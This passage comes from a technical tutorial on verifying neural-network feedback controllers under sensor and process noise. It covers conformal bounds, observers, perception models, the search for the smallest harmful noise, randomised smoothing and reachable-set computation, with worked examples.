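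If each reading stays inside the limits with probability c, and the readings are independent, then all T readings stay inside with probability c^T. For c = 0.99 and T = 100, this is about 0.37.

Sensor errors are rarely independent, so engineers often use the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, even when the events are dependent. To keep errors within the limits for all 100 steps of a run with 95% probability, each step may exceed them with probability 0.05/100, so the limits must cover 99.95% of errors at each step. Assuming independence would lower this only to 99.949%. With two channels, the 0.05/100 is split equally between them, so each needs 99.975% coverage.

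The union bound can be very pessimistic. If each step has a 99% chance of staying inside the limits, the bound guarantees nothing over 100 steps, because the 100 failure probabilities add up to one. But if all the bad readings come from the same few runs, such as those in the dark, nearly 99% of runs may stay inside the limits throughout.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a sample of past errors into a limit that a new error will respect with a chosen probability. Applied to whole runs, it doesn't need a union bound over the steps:

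1. Record N runs under the same conditions.
2. Give each run a score, which is its largest error at any step.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the acceptable probability of failure, α, and calculate (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The score at that position in the list is the limit.

With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, the limit is the 1,426th smallest score. If a new run's score is ranked with the other 1,500, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 places, so it is no higher than the limit with probability at least 1,426/1,501, or 95%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any dependence between the steps of a run.

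The runs, including the new one, must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but consecutive images from one run aren't, because each resembles the last. Runs recorded in summer aren't exchangeable with a run in winter. Retuning the controller can also break exchangeability, because it changes the path.

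Scoring whole runs also requires less data. A 95% limit needs at least 19 runs, while setting a separate 99.95% limit for each of 100 steps needs at least 1,999. With only 1,999 runs, each of those limits is the largest error seen at that step.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. With 1,500 runs, the true coverage of a particular limit is typically within about half a percentage point of 95%. Measuring 94.5% coverage on new runs therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, but 90% would suggest that conditions had changed.

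Calibration data can't show that the running system will stay in the conditions where the data were collected. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) considers a controller that plans in a compressed representation of camera images. The method calibrates both a conformal bound on prediction errors and a set that marks which inputs the data cover. This set helps with unfamiliar images, but the guarantee still assumes that errors in the running loop are exchangeable with the calibration errors.

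### Limits that depend on the state

A single noise bound for the whole run must be wide enough for the worst part of the route. A bound can instead vary with time, as the rover's does. Lin and colleagues used the rover's bound to decide when to switch on its headlights. For each state, they calculated how long the rover can drive in the dark before the growing error could bring it to a state that would be unsafe even with perfect estimates.

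Perception errors often depend more on where the system is than on the time. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. One network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, and a second network uses that estimate and the exact velocity to set the thrust. The training images varied in contrast, but the recorded runs used blurred images, which caused much larger errors in some parts of the track than in others.

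They divided the track into regions and gave each its own limit. A run's score in a region is its largest error while the car is there. The union bound now adds up failure probabilities over a few regions instead of 90 time steps, so with M regions, each may fail with probability α/M. They recorded 4,000 runs and used 500 to choose the boundaries, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 for testing. The boundaries and limits need separate runs because boundaries fitted to a set of runs would suit those runs better than a new one, which would break exchangeability.

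A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, chose the boundaries. It favoured small limits in regions the car visits often and at early steps, where an error has more time to grow in the reachability calculation.

On a track 1.8 units long, a single limit for all positions gave reachable sets up to 0.939 wide, too wide to be useful for most purposes. Seven equal regions reduced this to 0.203, and seven optimised regions to 0.115. An earlier method that varies the limit with time gave 0.225, which was better than the new method's 0.456 with two regions and the same settings. Seven regions took about five times as long to verify as the time-based limits, because the verifier has to split any reachable set that crosses a boundary and follow each part separately.

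In a follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues compared the methods more strictly. They tried several amounts of data for tuning the time-based method, and the best amount reduced its widest set to 0.177. This reduced the advantage of using seven regions from about a half to about a third. With seven regions, dividing the 5% failure probability unequally among them made almost no difference.

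In their second test, Geng and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale model racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A network and a filter estimate the car's heading error and its distance from a reference path. The controller adds the two estimates and steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the sum. The team therefore set a limit on the error in the sum. Separate limits would have allowed both errors to be at their worst together, even if that never happens. The same approach would work for the taxiing aircraft, whose steering rule uses only a·p̂ + b·θ̂, but changing the gains a and b would then also change the error variable.

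| Test and type of limit | Size of reachable sets | Verification time | New runs inside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, varying with time | 0.177 at the widest | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| Mountain car, seven regions | 0.115 at the widest | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Racing car, varying with time | 2.469 m² in total | 196 hours | 94.6% |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² in total | 213 hours | 97.5% |

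On the racing car, the regions reduced the area by only 0.5%, and the best proved distance from the wall rose from 20.0 to 21.1 cm. The gain was probably small because the controller switches abruptly. Whenever the estimated sum could have either sign, the tool has to follow both a full left and a full right turn, and this caused most of the splitting. Tighter limits on the error make such cases rarer but can't remove them. The regional limits contained more than the 95% of runs they were set for, probably because the union bound over nine regions is conservative.

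These guarantees are also weaker than worst-case proofs because they average over the starting states. The mountain car's recorded runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues calculated the set sizes from the middle fifth of this range. If all of the permitted 5% of failures started there, a quarter of the runs from that fifth would fail. Recording the calibration runs from a smaller range of starts would give a guarantee for that range.

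### Filters and observers

Many controllers use estimates from an observer instead of raw readings. An observer is a program that combines successive readings to estimate the whole state, including quantities that no sensor measures, such as a speed estimated from a series of positions. For these controllers, the error v is the observer's error, which may be much larger or smaller than the sensor's.

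One solution is to treat the observer as part of the sensor and calibrate its output. Geng and colleagues do this with the racing car's particle filter, which tracks 2,000 possible positions. A filter's errors tend to persist from one step to the next, so a calculation that assumes independent steps would be wrong. Scores computed over whole runs remain valid.

The other solution is to derive the observer's error from a limit on the raw error. Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, do this for an observer that stores five internal numbers. Each reading pushes these numbers, and without new readings they decay. The method trains one network to translate the plant's state into the internal numbers, and another to translate them back into an estimate of the state. For the settings in their examples, the bound on the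 final estimation error simplifies to

L(R/λ + b·v̄) + E

Here v̄ is the limit on the raw measurement error, and b describes how strongly that error builds up in the internal numbers, which decay at a rate of at least λ. R is the largest amount by which the first network violates the equation that defines a perfect observer. L is the Lipschitz constant of the second network, and E is the largest error from translating a state into internal numbers and back. The network verification tool α,β-CROWN certifies L, R and E for every state in a chosen region.

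The bound was applied to the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-state system that settles into a repeating cycle, using measurements of only the first state. The certified values are L = 23, R = 0.0077 and E = 0.023, and the chosen settings give λ = 2 and b ≈ 0.756. Without measurement noise, the estimate is eventually within 0.112 of the true state. With measurement errors of up to 0.033, the bound rises to 0.685. Sensor noise therefore adds about 0.57 to the bound, or 17 times the maximum measurement error. An engineer who put the sensor limit of 0.033 directly into the loop equation would have no proof that it covers the observer's error.

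The bound applies only after the observer has settled, so a proof about the first few seconds must use the larger start-up error. The oscillator also has no control input, and Berin-Costain and colleagues leave controlled systems to future work. For controlled systems, the engineer can include the observer's internal variables in the state x and use only the raw error as v. This describes the loop exactly, but here it would add five dimensions to the calculation.

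A faster observer shortens the start-up period but can amplify noise. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) proves this trade-off for a family of networks with memory. The gain κ sets the observer's speed, and ℓ is the number of derivatives of the readings needed to determine the state. The start-up error eventually decays like e^(−κt), but the part of the error bound due to persistent noise grows like κ^ℓ. If ℓ is 3, doubling the gain makes that part eight times as large.

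### Pixels, scenes and estimated states

With a camera, the engineer also has to decide whether to describe the noise as a change in the pixels, a change in the scene or an error in the estimated state.

A pixel box allows every pixel to change independently by up to a fixed amount. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) compared such boxes with changes in brightness and contrast. The tests used a prototype Airbus network that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people in greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, and covered the 1,145 test images that it classified correctly. The network was far more sensitive to pixel noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

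Part of this difference follows from the definitions. A brightness change adds the same amount to all 1,024 pixels, so a box of ±0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1, along with many patterns that no change in lighting would produce. A network that withstands every perturbation in the box therefore withstands those brightness changes, but one that withstands the brightness changes may still fail on other perturbations in the box. Elboher and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise but can't predict the light outdoors. Their study covers single images, not a closed loop.

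A pixel box suits electronic noise but not camera movement. If the camera turns slightly, the edge of a white line shifts, and some pixels change from nearly black to nearly white. A box wide enough to allow this change at every pixel contains almost every possible image, so a proof over the whole box will fail.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) derives limits on the pixels from a model of the scene. The method divides the picture into objects, such as the cart and the pole in the pole-balancing task. The state determines how far each object moves or turns in the image. For a range of states, the tool DeepG calculates lower and upper limits on each pixel of each object as linear functions of the movement. The method then combines the objects into one picture, allowing for objects that hide others, and passes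 the limits through the controller and the equations of motion. Because the limits remain tied to the movement, the pixels can't all vary independently, as they can in a box that bounds each pixel separately.

They tested controllers that read only images in three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a two-part arm. With colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, the method produced useful reachable sets several steps ahead. Earlier methods of this type couldn't produce a guaranteed set for the cart or the arm even one step ahead. Calculating the pixel limits took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. The sets widened with every step, especially for the second part of the arm. The arm's sets widened faster with the largest images, but this may be partly because each image size had its own controller.

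These experiments include no camera error. The image is an exact function of the state, and only the objects' positions are uncertain. Camera tilt could be modelled as another movement, and the definitions also allow for brightness and contrast, but blur, dirt and reflections would each need their own formula. The method also needs a scene that divides neatly into objects, and using it with a real camera would require further evidence that the camera's images match the simulated ones.

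A learned image model can include variation that nobody has a formula for. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a network that generates observations from the state and additional numbers that represent variation between images. The verification covers every allowed value of these numbers, so the proof is about the generated observations. It applies to the real camera only if the network can generate every observation the camera might produce. Waite and colleagues consider it an open question whether learned image models in general can do this.

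Modelling the noise as an error on the estimated state, as in the taxiing study, is simplest for the verification tool because it replaces thousands of pixels with one or two numbers. This error covers blur, fog and mistakes by the network without a separate model of each, provided they occur in the data. A controller that turns images directly into commands has no state estimate, so the engineer has to model the pixels or the scene, or measure the error in the command instead.

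Limits on the state error also leave out how the error depends on the image. They allow an overestimate in one frame and an equally large underestimate in the next, even if two nearly identical images could never produce both. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which keep part of this link. A contract gives a set of possible estimates for each state over a stated range of environments. The set must contain the real perception system's outputs, and the loop must stay safe for every estimate in it. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing and proved that the loop is safe under them, but they could only test whether the real perception system stays within its contract.

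## Checking a single network decision and finding the smallest harmful noise

The simplest use of a noise set is to check one decision. The engineer picks a state and draws a box around it that contains every reading the sensor could give there. A program called a network verifier then checks whether any reading in the box makes the network issue a command outside an allowed set.

The size of the box should be based on the noise. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, an agent moves across a grid, and random noise shifts its readings by up to half a cell in either direction on each axis. The verification queries use a box of the same size.

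### Bounding a network by hand

The controller from the worked example, sat(y) = relu(y + 1) − relu(y − 1) − 1, has only two neurons, so an engineer can work out its bounds by hand. Suppose the state is 1 and the sensor error is at most 0.2, so the reading y lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The engineer wants to prove that the command is at least 0.7. The true range of commands is 0.8 to 1, because over this range the controller passes readings up to 1 through unchanged and clips higher ones to 1.

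Interval arithmetic computes a range for each neuron separately. Here relu(y + 1) lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and relu(y − 1) between 0 and 0.2. The command then has a lower bound of 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6 and an upper bound of 2.2 − 0 − 1 = 1.2. This range is sound but too wide to prove the requirement. A command of 0.6 would need y to be 0.8 in one neuron and 1.2 in the other, but both neurons receive the same reading.

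Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each neuron with straight lines in y. Since y + 1 is always positive in this box, relu(y + 1) is exactly y + 1, and the command simplifies to y − relu(y − 1). The other neuron bends at y = 1. The straight line joining its endpoints, 0.5y − 0.4, lies on or above it throughout the box, and any line α(y − 1) with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. Substituting these lines gives

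0.5y + 0.4 ≤ command ≤ y − α(y − 1)

The left side is at least 0.8, which proves the requirement. The right side is at most 1.2 − 0.2α, so choosing α = 1 gives an upper limit of 1. Both limits then match the true range. Verifiers adjust slopes such as α to tighten the limits, since α = 0 would leave the upper limit at 1.2.

Linear relaxation isn't always exact. If y ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, both neurons bend inside the box, and even the best slopes give a command range of ±1.017 instead of the true ±1. Splitting the box at zero makes the range exact, because each half then contains only one bend. The same calculation gives commands between −1 and 0 for the left half and between 0 and 1 for the right.

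Larger networks need the same two techniques applied many times. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that does this, α,β-CROWN, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It carries the straight lines backwards from the output to the input, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Before starting a proof, the tool searches for a reading that violates the requirement. If it finds none, it computes the bounds and splits every box that remains inconclusive, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics card. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

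Splitting the input box works best with few inputs. Halving every side of a box with four inputs gives 16 smaller boxes, but with 61 inputs it gives more than 10¹⁸. For networks with many inputs, verifiers can instead split on whether an individual neuron is on or off.

### What a single check leaves out

A successful check proves that every allowed misreading at one state leads to an allowed command. The next state also depends on the plant, which isn't part of the query, so the verifier would give the same answer for a different plant. In the worked example, a state of 1 and a command between 0.8 and 1 lead to a next state between 0.2 and 0.4. If the plant tripled the distance at each step instead of multiplying it by 1.2, the next state would be between 2 and 2.2, and the controller could never bring it back, because its strongest command is 1.

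The check therefore can't rule out a collision ten steps later, when the system is in a state the engineer hasn't checked. It doesn't cover process noise either, because the query doesn't include disturbances such as wind gusts. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) likewise concludes that verifying such controllers has to cover their behaviour over time and their interaction with the environment, as well as the robustness of the network's output.

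The result also depends on which commands the engineer forbids. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues checked a network that parks a simulated car using 61 laser distance readings. They listed six dangerous commands, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn next to a parked car. Using the verifier Marabou, they confirmed that the network gave none of these commands on clean readings from three successful parking runs.

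They then added random noise to the readings, drew 1,000 samples at each noise level and ran a query for each. In one test, 11% of the samples produced the forbidden command. At higher noise levels the rate usually fell again, partly because the car often didn't move, which counted as passing. These percentages don't prove anything about a noise set, because each query covered one noisy reading instead of a box of readings.

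### From one decision to a whole run

The easiest way to extend single checks to a whole run is to prove that no allowed sensor error changes any action. If the network chooses from a fixed list of actions and there is no process noise, the run with sensor errors is then identical to the run without them, so one simulation is enough to show whether it is safe.

This condition is stricter than safety requires. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of the video game Pong, where a wrong move matters little while the ball is far from the paddle. But if an error can change even one such move, the proof for the whole run fails.

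The check can also run while the system operates. The Aerospace Controls Laboratory at MIT describes GUARDIAN, which uses a network verifier to bound the current state estimate under possible disturbances to the observation. A safety filter, built with a modified form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, then adjusts the command to be safe for the verified range of states. The filter is the part of the method that uses the plant's equations.

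*Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that allows the controller's actions to change and tracks the consequences. It finds the smallest sensor error that can make the control loop fail from a given starting state.

Because sensor error affects the plant only through the command, two misreadings that trigger the same action lead to exactly the same next state. The endless variety of possible error sequences therefore reduces to a finite tree of action sequences, which the method searches as follows:

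1. At the current state, find the action that the network chooses with a perfect reading. This branch of the tree has a cost of zero.
2. For every other action, find the smallest error that triggers it. The verifier can only answer whether a box of a given size contains such an error, so the method uses binary search, halving the range of possible sizes with each query. Reaching a precision of 0.01% of the sensor's range takes about 14 queries.
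3. Add all these branches to a queue, with the required error as the cost.
4. Take the cheapest branch from the queue, simulate its action for one step, and repeat from the new state.
5. Stop when a branch reaches an unsafe state. The result is the largest error needed anywhere on the path to it.

The earlier controller, which always pushes towards the target with strength 1, makes a good example because it has only two actions. The plant is again x_next = 1.2x − u. The run starts at 0.3, lasts three steps, and fails if the state gets more than 1.2 from the target. The controller pushes the wrong way only if the error changes the sign of the reading, so the error must be at least slightly larger than the distance to the target.

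With perfect readings, the state goes from 0.3 to −0.64, then to 0.232 and −0.72, and the run is safe. The queue now contains one wrong push for each of the three decisions, requiring errors of 0.3, 0.64 and 0.232. The search tries the push that requires the smallest error. This push moves the state from 0.232 to 1.28 and the run fails, so the smallest harmful error is 0.232.

The search always follows the branch that needs the smallest error, so the first unsafe path it finds gives the minimum, 0.232. If another unsafe path needed only smaller errors, the search would have followed its branches first and stopped there. An engineer who runs out of time can still use a partial search. Any failure not yet found must pass through a branch in the queue, so it needs an error at least as large as the smallest one required by any queued branch.

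The example also shows that the smallest harmful error depends on the length of the run and its starting state. With only two steps, it would be 0.3. A run that starts at 0.17 can fail in its first step with an error only slightly above 0.17, so the guarantee for a start at 0.3 doesn't cover it.

### Results on four systems

Krish and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on four simulated systems. They expressed each error as a percentage of the sensor's full range and allowed the same percentage in every noisy channel.

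| System | Number of actions | Smallest harmful error found | Equivalent in physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 0.63% | 385 feet in distance and 2.3 degrees in each angle |
| Pole on a cart (CartPole) | 2 | 1.6% | 0.8 degrees in the pole's angle |
| Formation flight | 16 | 7.1% | About 71 feet in position |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 0.1% | 0.01 units in height |

The collision-avoidance network is a compressed version of ACAS Xu, a system that gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. The search ran backwards from collisions, defined as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other, until it reached a safe earlier state. Searching backwards removes the need for a limit on the number of steps. The error of 0.63% is a share of the distance sensor's 60,760-foot range, so it equals about 383 feet, more than three-quarters of the collision distance.

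The team then repeated the search with errors in only some channels. The most sensitive channel was the direction to the other aircraft, where an error of 1.38%, or about 5 degrees, could cause a collision on its own. The error had to reach 2.25%, or about 8 degrees, in the other aircraft's relative heading, and more than 10%, or over a mile, in the distance. When the direction reading was perfect, the smallest harmful error in the other two channels together rose to 2.14%. Improving the direction sensor would therefore help far more than improving the distance sensor.

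An engineer whose sensors have different relative accuracies can't tell from these percentages whether sensor noise could make the loop fail. Scaling each channel by its measured noise limit instead of its full range would be better. A result of 1.7 would then mean that errors must reach 1.7 times the measured limits before the loop can fail.

For CartPole, Krish and colleagues limited the runs to 15 steps and compared their search with three published attacks, which look for harmful errors but aren't guaranteed to find the smallest. They ran each attack 50 times from a start where the smallest harmful error was 1.6%. The best attack, which trains a second network to choose the errors, first succeeded at 1.65% and succeeded every time at 2.5%. The two simpler attacks first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. Someone who tested the controller with only those two would have overestimated the error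 it tolerates by a factor of about eight.

The worst Lunar Lander start was already close to failure, because it was 0.45 units to the side of the landing pad's centre and the craft must land within 0.5. The smallest harmful noise for a set of starts can therefore depend mostly on how near the set comes to the boundary of the verified region.

A single wrong reading did not cause a failure in any of the four systems. Most of the unsafe paths in the two aircraft systems needed errors in over three-quarters of their steps. These results don't rule out a failure from a single larger error, because the search minimises the size of the largest error, not the number of errors.

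### Limits of the search

The full guarantee holds only for the starting state the engineer chose, or for the chosen collision state when the search runs backwards. To cover a range of states, Krish and colleagues repeated the search from many of them, using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that picks promising points to try next. For collision avoidance, this method usually found a minimum noise level of 0.65%, whereas a regular grid had found 0.63%. Even less noise could be enough at a state between the grid points, so 0.63% is an upper limit on the true minimum over all collisions.

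The number of actions and steps also limits the method. With 16 actions, a five-step run has more than a million possible action sequences, although the search doesn't usually have to explore them all. A controller with continuous commands has infinitely many. The original formation-flight controller had continuous commands, so the team had to train a version with 16 actions. When they replayed the harmful errors on the original controller, the aircraft came close to each other but didn't collide. This doesn't show that the original is safer, because different errors might make it fail.

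The method also excludes process noise, such as gusts. With gusts, each action would lead to a set of possible next states, so the tree of single states would not cover every case. Methods that track sets of states can include gusts and many starting states. An engineer can repeat such a proof with larger and larger sensor errors to find an error size that is certainly safe. The smallest harmful error may be larger than this, because the computed sets are over-approximations.

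### Adding noise to the controller on purpose

Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee by adding noise to the controller's input. At each step, the computer draws a random number for each channel from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and adds it to the reading. The network receives x + v + Δ, where v is the sensor error as before and Δ is the added noise.

The engineer measures v to find out how wrong the sensor can be, but chooses Δ freely to make the controller less sensitive to v, so a larger σ doesn't represent a worse sensor. The sensor's own electronic noise can replace Δ only if it is Gaussian, equally strong in every channel and independent at each step.

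The guarantee works because a sensor error only shifts the centre of the Gaussian distribution. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, and the network receives mostly the same inputs as before. Suppose the smoothed controller succeeds with probability p when there is no sensor error. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with sensor errors of total size B, it succeeds with probability at least

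Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 99%, the guaranteed success rate is 91% for B = σ and 63% for B = 2σ.

The proof is difficult because each sensor error may depend on what has happened so far, including the random noise the controller has already added. The combined noise over a run is then no longer a shifted Gaussian, so the standard smoothing proof for single images doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues show that the guarantee is no worse than if the whole error occurred in one channel at the first step. In that case the noise is a shifted Gaussian, which gives the formula.

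The method needs only enough test runs to estimate p, not the plant's equations or the network's weights. It also covers random process noise if gusts in the test runs follow the same distribution as those in operation, but it doesn't cover worst-case gusts.

Its main weakness is that B is the total error over the run, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. An error of 0.2 at each of 100 steps gives B = 2. With σ = 0.2, that is ten standard deviations, so the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. To keep B equal to σ, the error at each step could be only 0.02. Using 10,000 runs for each estimate, Kumar and colleagues found useful guarantees for CartPole and for a version of Pong that ends after one point. The guaranteed average scores were higher than those of unprotected networks under an actual attack. The guarantees were not useful for a full game of Pong.

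*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also applies smoothing to single decisions. The network gives every action a score, and the method averages each score over many noisy copies of the reading. A larger gap between the two highest averages guarantees that the action will stay the same under larger errors. Increasing σ makes the averages less sensitive to errors but can also bring them closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. Controllers for the game Freeway tolerated a σ of up to 1.0, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most controllers for Pong.

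Before Krish and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also built a tree of possible runs and explored it in order of increasing error. Their search gives the lowest total reward that a smoothed controller can receive for each error size. Krish and colleagues instead use the original network, search for a safety failure and return the exact errors that cause it.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the guarantees on reward to a measure that also penalises variation between runs, so occasional very bad results lower the score even when the average is good. Training the controller to avoid risk generally improved the guaranteed value, especially for large sensor errors, but too much risk aversion made the controller overly cautious and reduced the value again. A guarantee on this measure doesn't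 prove that every run avoids unsafe states.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, also use smoothing, but apply it to the camera's network instead of the controller. The network estimates the grip of a car's tyres from an image. They add noise to the image many times and take the median estimate. If a disturbance to the image is no larger than the standard deviation of the added noise, the median must stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates from the undisturbed image. They widen this interval to allow for the network's ordinary error, and pass it to a steering controller designed to work for every value inside. Larger disturbances require a wider interval, which makes the controller more cautious and, at the extreme, makes it stop the car.

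These guarantees apply only while the added noise is in use, and that noise can make the controller much worse. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate of every controller tested to about 65% when there was no attack. The researchers therefore deployed their controller without smoothing, so the certificate doesn't cover it. They used the certificate only to check how smoothly the trained network responds.

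## Tracking noise through reachable sets

Methods that follow sets of states instead of single runs can work forward, computing where the loop can go from the allowed starting states, or backward, computing which states can lead to failure.

### One forward step with both kinds of noise

Everett and colleagues developed an early forward method that accepts sensor error v and process noise w together. It computes each new set from the current one:

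1. Widen the current set of states by the limits on v. The wider set contains every reading the network could receive.
2. Bound the network over the wider set with linear relaxation, which gives an upper and a lower linear function of the reading.
3. For each face of the next set, take the function that pushes the state further towards that face, and put it into the plant's equation in place of the network.
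4. Write the reading as x + v. The next state is now a linear expression in x, v and w, so the worst v and w lie at the ends of their intervals, and the signs of the coefficients show which ends.
5. Find the worst x in the current set with a linear program, which is a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The result is the position of the face.

Their main test system is a vehicle on a line with position p and speed s. The command u is an acceleration that the vehicle holds for one second:

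p_next = p + s + 0.5u + w₁
s_next = s + u + w₂

A simple linear controller can stand in for the network, so that an engineer can do one step by hand without any relaxation. Suppose the command is u = −0.4y₁ − y₂, where y₁ = p + v₁ is the measured position and y₂ = s + v₂ is the measured speed. Substituting it into the plant gives

p_next = 0.8p + 0.5s − 0.2v₁ − 0.5v₂ + w₁
s_next = −0.4p − 0.4v₁ − v₂ + w₂

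The vehicle starts with a position between 0.9 and 1.1 and a speed between −0.1 and 0.1. The next set is centred on a position of 0.8 and a speed of −0.4. Its half-width in each direction is the sum of the absolute value of each coefficient times the half-width of its variable. Without noise, the half-width in position is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.13.

| Half-width of the next set | Position | Speed |
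|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Sensor error of up to 0.05 in both readings | 0.165 | 0.11 |
| Process noise of up to 0.05 in both states | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.215 | 0.16 |
| No noise, any command paired with any state | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Sensor error, any command paired with any state | 0.305 | 0.31 |

Sensor error widens the range of possible speeds more than process noise of the same size, because the controller multiplies the two sensor errors by 0.4 and 1 and adds them, so the acceleration can be wrong by up to 1.4 times the size of one error. It widens the range of possible positions less, because the position shifts by only half the acceleration error within the step.

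The last two rows omit the link between state and command. In this example the controller subtracts the measured speed, so the old speed cancels out of the equation for the new one. A method that pairs any command with any state loses that cancellation, which makes its reachable set six times too wide in speed even without noise. This extra width is larger than the effect of either noise.

A box also contains combinations of position and speed that sensor error can't produce. A misreading changes the position p by half as much as it changes the speed s, so it has no effect on 2p − s. The range of 2p − s has a half-width of 0.3 with or without sensor error, and 0.45 with process noise. A method that only bounds p and s separately can't represent this difference.

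### Extra looseness from sensor error

With a real network, sensor error can also make the relaxation looser, as the one-state loop x_next = 1.2x − sat(x + v) + w shows. Suppose x lies between 0.7 and 0.9, with process noise of up to 0.2 and no sensor error. The readings never reach the bend in the controller at 1, so the relaxation is exact and the method correctly finds that the next state is at most 0.38.

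A sensor error of up to 0.2 gives the same true limit, 0.38, but the readings now run from 0.5 to 1.1, a range that includes the controller's bend. The best straight line below the controller over this range is (5y + 0.5)/6, which raises the computed limit to 0.413. Process noise has no such effect in the step where it acts, but it widens the set of states that the network receives in the next step.

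For each face, Everett and colleagues' method applies only the upper or the lower limit on the command, and stops with an error if the command violates the other. This error never occurred in their tests. An engineer can avoid it by building both limits into the network with extra ReLU neurons, as the function sat does.

### Many steps

Errors in the shape of the reachable set build up over repeated steps. In the vehicle example, the real loop shrinks any deviation by about 55% per step on average. A box calculation uses only the sizes of the coefficients, so it ignores the minus sign that makes a high position lead to a low speed. As a result, the box's half-width in position stays at about 0.125 without noise and grows at every step with noise.

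| Half-width in position after 12 steps | Sensor error of up to 0.05 | Process noise of up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Box with limits on p and s | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Same box, starting from a single point | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Set with limits on p and 2p + 2.5s | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The last row also uses a set with four sides, so it takes no more computation. It works because q = 2p + 2.5s fits the loop's motion. Without noise, the next p is 0.4p + 0.2q and the next q is −0.2p + 0.4q, so the limits shrink by at least 40% per step once q has settled in proportion to p. Everett and colleagues let the user choose the directions of the faces, and note that choosing them well would tighten their results. Adding more faces also helps, but the computing time grows in proportion to their number.

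Another remedy is to split the starting set, follow each piece separately and take the union of the results. In a noise-free test of the vehicle with a small network, the basic method took 0.63 seconds and produced a set 849 times the area of the smallest box around the simulated states. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces reduced that ratio to about 21 but increased the time to 9.87 seconds. An older method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that needs more computation, took 20.31 seconds without splitting and had a ratio of 207.

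Splitting the starting set can't remove the growth that noise causes, as the row for a single starting point shows. The noise takes a new value at each step, so an engineer would have to split it at each step too. Splitting it into four pieces and following every combination for 12 steps would produce about 17 million sets. It takes less computation to split the readings within one step, bound the network's output on each piece, and merge the results before the next step.

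A third option is to treat several steps as one problem. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, do this by writing the network and the plant as constraints on the states at each step, with a separate noise variable for each step. The solver then searches directly for the most extreme final state, without enclosing the intermediate sets in boxes. In the vehicle example with sensor error, this gives the true position half-width of 0.182 after two steps, while two separate box calculations give 0.222. The optimisation problem grows with each added step, so the method usually splits a long run into blocks of several steps.

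In continuous time, the edges of a box can move according to differential equations. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli, 2023) gives the lower and upper edge of each state its own equation. A plant with n states becomes a system with 2n states, and a single simulation of it produces all the boxes. The equations include a bounded disturbance w on the plant, but the network reads the exact state. To include sensor error, an engineer could bound the network's output over a box widened by v, as Everett and colleagues do.

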